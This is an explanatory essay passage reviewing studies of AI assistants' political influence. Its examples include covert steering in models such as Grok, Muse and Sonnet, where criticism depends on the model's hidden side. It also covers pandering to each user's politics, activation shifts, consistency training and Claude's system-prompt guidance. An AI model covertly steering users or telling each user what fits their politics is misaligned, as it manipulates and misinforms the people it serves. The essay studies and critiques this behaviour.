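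Two AI classifiers then checked whether each reply criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and whether it stated a view as the model's own. In the hypothetical framing, 31 per cent of replies were one-sidedly critical, and 85 per cent of those disclosed no view. The criticism also depended on which side the model had picked, so the results fit the definition of covert steering. Models criticised the user's position in 46 per cent of replies when the user leaned against their side, and in 16 per cent when the user agreed with it.

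The gap between 46 and 16 per cent is better evidence of steering than the 85 per cent figure. The researchers tested both leanings equally often, so about a quarter of the critical replies must have gone to users who already agreed with the model. Those replies would not have steered users towards the model's side.

The figures for disclosure also combine two different faults. Grok presented an open question as settled, beginning all six of its replies on student debt with "No." The classifiers rarely found a stated view in Grok's replies because it did not present its verdicts as its own opinion, though its side was obvious. Sonnet's reply about rent was subtler. It offered to stress-test the user's view that the question was unacceptable, then suggested that the view was "probably too absolute". Pradhan and colleagues present this reply as covert, but it also contains the words "my tentative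 take", so covert and open steering can be hard to tell apart.

AI models scored the answers and marked the disclosures, so few of these findings rest on human judgement. The researchers used one English wording for each framing and asked single questions rather than holding long conversations. They always gave the user a leaning, so the results do not show what happens when someone with no opinion asks.

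### Muse and Sonnet

Muse and Sonnet both usually gave no verdict on policy questions, and Muse did not state a view of its own in any of its 282 scored policy replies. But when they had to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the questions and Sonnet on only 4 per cent. Muse is like a teacher who has firm politics but keeps them private, while Sonnet is more like one who hasn't made up their mind.

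The comparison may make Sonnet look better than it is, because a forced choice cannot distinguish a weak position from a habit of hedging. Such a habit can be superficial. Triedman and Shmatikov found that Claude Opus 4, an older model, refused to take a side on gun control 83 per cent of the time, but stopped refusing once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones.

Muse is the best evidence for withholding views. It kept its strong positions on policy questions private, and its influence on users towards them was too small to distinguish from zero. But across all five topics, it criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 19 per cent of its hypothetical replies, and like every other model, it did so more often when the user disagreed with it. Muse almost never stated a view on any topic, so its silence cannot explain why its policy answers were balanced. Its silence also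 did not prevent steering on other topics, just as a teacher's silence does not prevent it.

A model can also have a position that its answers don't show. Ministral's answers on policy matched the user's leaning almost perfectly. Pradhan and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which side Ministral would pick. The probe was right 88 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 53 per cent.

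They next tested whether this internal signal affects the answers by shifting a model's activity away from its own side while it replied. Qwen's hypothetical replies moved from 1.29 points in favour of its side to 1.76 points against it. A random shift of the same size had almost no effect. The targeted shift also had almost no effect when the model was writing an argument on request. Developers could therefore reduce a model's influence on users without removing the position behind it. The method is still crude, since the full shift garbled about half of Ministral's replies and barely changed Muse's.

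### Bias that one answer cannot show

Some slants appear only when someone compares a model's answers on different subjects, so a user who sees just one answer cannot detect them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) compares models' answers to the same requests about 50 pairs of subjects, one associated with the left and one with the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws and movements.

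Unequal treatment is evidence of bias only if the two subjects deserve equal treatment. Two large religions plausibly do. But the researchers also paired systemic racism, which involves factual claims about society, with rugged individualism, which is mostly an ideal. Under the epistemic criterion, an assistant should treat two subjects differently if the evidence about them differs.

An AI that discloses its view may have little effect on users' own views, at least in politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued about universal basic income during people's ordinary use. Participants whose usual topics fitted the subject had more than twice as many of these conversations as others, but were no more persuaded. The researchers suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something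 else is much less persuasive than the long, fact-filled exchanges in survey experiments.

This is reassuring about elections, but less so about personal advice. When someone asks whether to report a colleague's mistake, the whole answer is about that decision. Covert steering can be wrong even when it fails, because the person asked for help and received an undisclosed attempt to influence them.

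### Agreeing with whoever asks

An assistant can also fail in the opposite way, by adopting each user's politics. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok with AI-written personas who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without stating their ideology. In 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the persona's initial view. They recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for extreme personas, and the chatbots sometimes encouraged them to act on their views.

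Pandering is worse on vaccines and elections than on immigration policy, because it can also leave users misinformed about settled facts.

An assistant can adapt to a user's politics even when the user is not discussing politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested this by putting statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters in ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asking it eight questions on other topics. The answers varied with the politics the statements implied. Without such statements, the answers most resembled those for left-leaning users, so an assistant can have a default slant and still adapt to the user.

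Models can infer a user's politics from a few statements. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), an AI persona playing the user gradually revealed its politics over seven messages, and researchers then had each system estimate the user's political position on a scale from 0 to 10. The systems treated four revealing statements as signs of a political identity, not only as opinions on the topic.

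An assistant can harmlessly adapt its examples to the user. For instance, it can explain a carbon tax to a farmer using the price of diesel and to a commuter using the price of petrol. Adaptation becomes a problem when it changes the substance of the answer. If the government teacher claimed to have voted Republican when talking to Republican students and Democratic when talking to Democratic students, the teacher would be lying to at least one group. Similarly, an assistant that adjusts its stated view to suit each user is not disclosing its own view. A company can check for this by having users with opposite politics ask the assistant what it thinks and comparing the answers.

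### Three disclosure policies

A company could tell its assistant to withhold its position and stay balanced. The best argument for this policy is that millions of users might give the assistant's opinion more weight than it deserves when that opinion depends on the wording of a prompt or the results of a web search. Muse's policy answers suggest that a model with strong positions can keep them out of its advice.

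The objection to withholding is that users cannot tell whether the assistant's balance is real. If its answers are slanted, its silence about its own view leaves them with no warning. Outsiders can check for a slant by using the method of Pradhan and colleagues to ask each question from both sides. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* recommends independent audits to detect whether a chatbot has begun to give more politicised answers to the same prompts. A single user can run a rough check by asking again in a new conversation and expressing the opposite leaning. Most will not, so withholding needs audits more than the other policies do.

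Under a second policy, the assistant would disclose its position and invite disagreement, much as in soft-directive teaching. Pradhan and colleagues argue that models should disclose when their own position is shaping their advice, so that users can see this influence and outsiders can measure it. They think this is feasible because Sonnet already discloses in nearly half of its critical replies.

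But disclosure may not make users any harder to influence. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a system tended to flatter them changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. In their own data, replies that disclosed a view pushed harder on average than those that did not. Disclosure may not have caused this difference, since a strongly opinionated reply is more likely to include a phrase such as "I think". Still, a company cannot assume that adding such a phrase will make a reply less influential.

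If the assistant volunteered its position on every open question, it would give opinions to people who only wanted an explanation. When it does disclose a view, the wording matters. "I believe the tax is unfair" suggests that the assistant has considered the matter and reached a conviction. The assistant would claim less and help the reader more by saying, "When I have to pick a side on this tax, I usually side with its opponents, so you may want to check whether I have been fair to its supporters."

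The third policy is to disclose only when asked. This avoids giving users opinions they don't want while still directly answering those who ask. An adult who sincerely asks what the assistant thinks may find a refusal evasive, as students sometimes do with teachers.

The weakness of disclosing a view only when asked is that people ask only if they suspect there is something to learn. In the experiments on advice, users wanted help thinking and never asked what the model thought, so this policy would not have changed the covert steering. When someone does ask, a long conversation may already have shifted the model's answer towards the user's own politics.

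These policies conflict less if the company first considers the answer the assistant is about to give. Adding an unrequested opinion to a balanced answer increases the assistant's influence and protects nobody. But an answer that criticises only one side already influences the user, and stating the lean at least warns them. The company should first try to make answers on open questions balanced, then have the assistant declare any lean that remains. When a user asks for its view, the assistant can describe its tendency or decline, but it should not claim to have none if tests show otherwise. Declining is better when a sixteen-year-old asks about an election, for the same reasons that apply to the teacher.

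None of this covers settled questions, on which an assistant, like a teacher, should not present the answer as a personal view.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic publishes much of the *system prompt* for its assistant Claude, the instructions the company places at the start of each conversation. Phan and colleagues reproduce the section on political even-handedness from the Claude Opus 4.7 prompt, which first appeared in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026). In that section, Anthropic tells Claude to be "cautious about sharing personal opinions on political topics where debate is ongoing". Claude need not deny having opinions, but it may decline to share them to avoid influencing people or because doing so seems inappropriate, as a person might at work. It can give a fair overview of existing positions instead.

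The guidance thus permits Claude to withhold its view but does not require it to. If Claude shares a view, it should offer alternatives and avoid being heavy-handed or repetitive. When a user asks for a persuasive argument, Claude should present it as the case that defenders would make, then add opposing perspectives. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) keeps these rules in shorter form.

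Anthropic's reason resembles Stenhouse's. Its *election safeguards update* says that Claude's answers should help people "reach their own conclusions" and not steer them towards a viewpoint. Anthropic also applies the rule to its own interests. In June 2026 it suspended access to two of its models to comply with American export controls, and in another prompt it tells Claude to describe those controls accurately without giving an opinion on them. This is sensible, because the controls restricted Anthropic, and users could hardly tell Claude's opinion of them from lobbying by the company.

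The guidance is weakest in its test for when to be cautious. "Where debate is ongoing" is close to the behavioural criterion, so it could call for caution about whether the 2020 election was stolen, which politicians still debate. The guidance concerns personal opinions and asks for accurate accounts, so it does not forbid a plain "no" to that question. But a model has to infer that the user is asking for a fact, even if the user phrases the question as "Do you think it was stolen?"

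Phan and colleagues tested the guidance by adding it to Claude Opus 4.7 and repeating their paired questions. They scored the responses on *sentiment consistency*, which measures whether the tone and framing are equally favourable to both subjects in a pair, and *helpfulness consistency*, which measures whether the model does what the user asked.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Average |
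|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 without the guidance | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the guidance | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B before consistency training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |

They conclude that a prompt alone does not remove covert bias, because the gain in balance came with an equal loss in helpfulness. Part of that loss comes from how they define helpfulness. Their judge takes marks off for lengthy opposing arguments, which the guidance tells Claude to include, so the rise in sentiment consistency is a real but limited success. They got a larger improvement by training Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, on about 1,000 prompts, rewarding answers that were both substantive and balanced. This suggests that developers can reduce covert steering more through training than by adding instructions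 afterwards.

The guidance also applies only on Claude's website and mobile apps, because Anthropic does not use these prompts for developers who connect to the model directly. Pradhan and colleagues tested Sonnet through a direct connection and instructed it only to be a helpful assistant, so their results may not match what users of the app see. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude could describe rules for ending abusive conversations that the published prompt no longer contained, and concluded that important parts of the full prompt remain unpublished. Anyone who wants to know how Claude handles political opinions therefore has to test its answers as well as read the rules.
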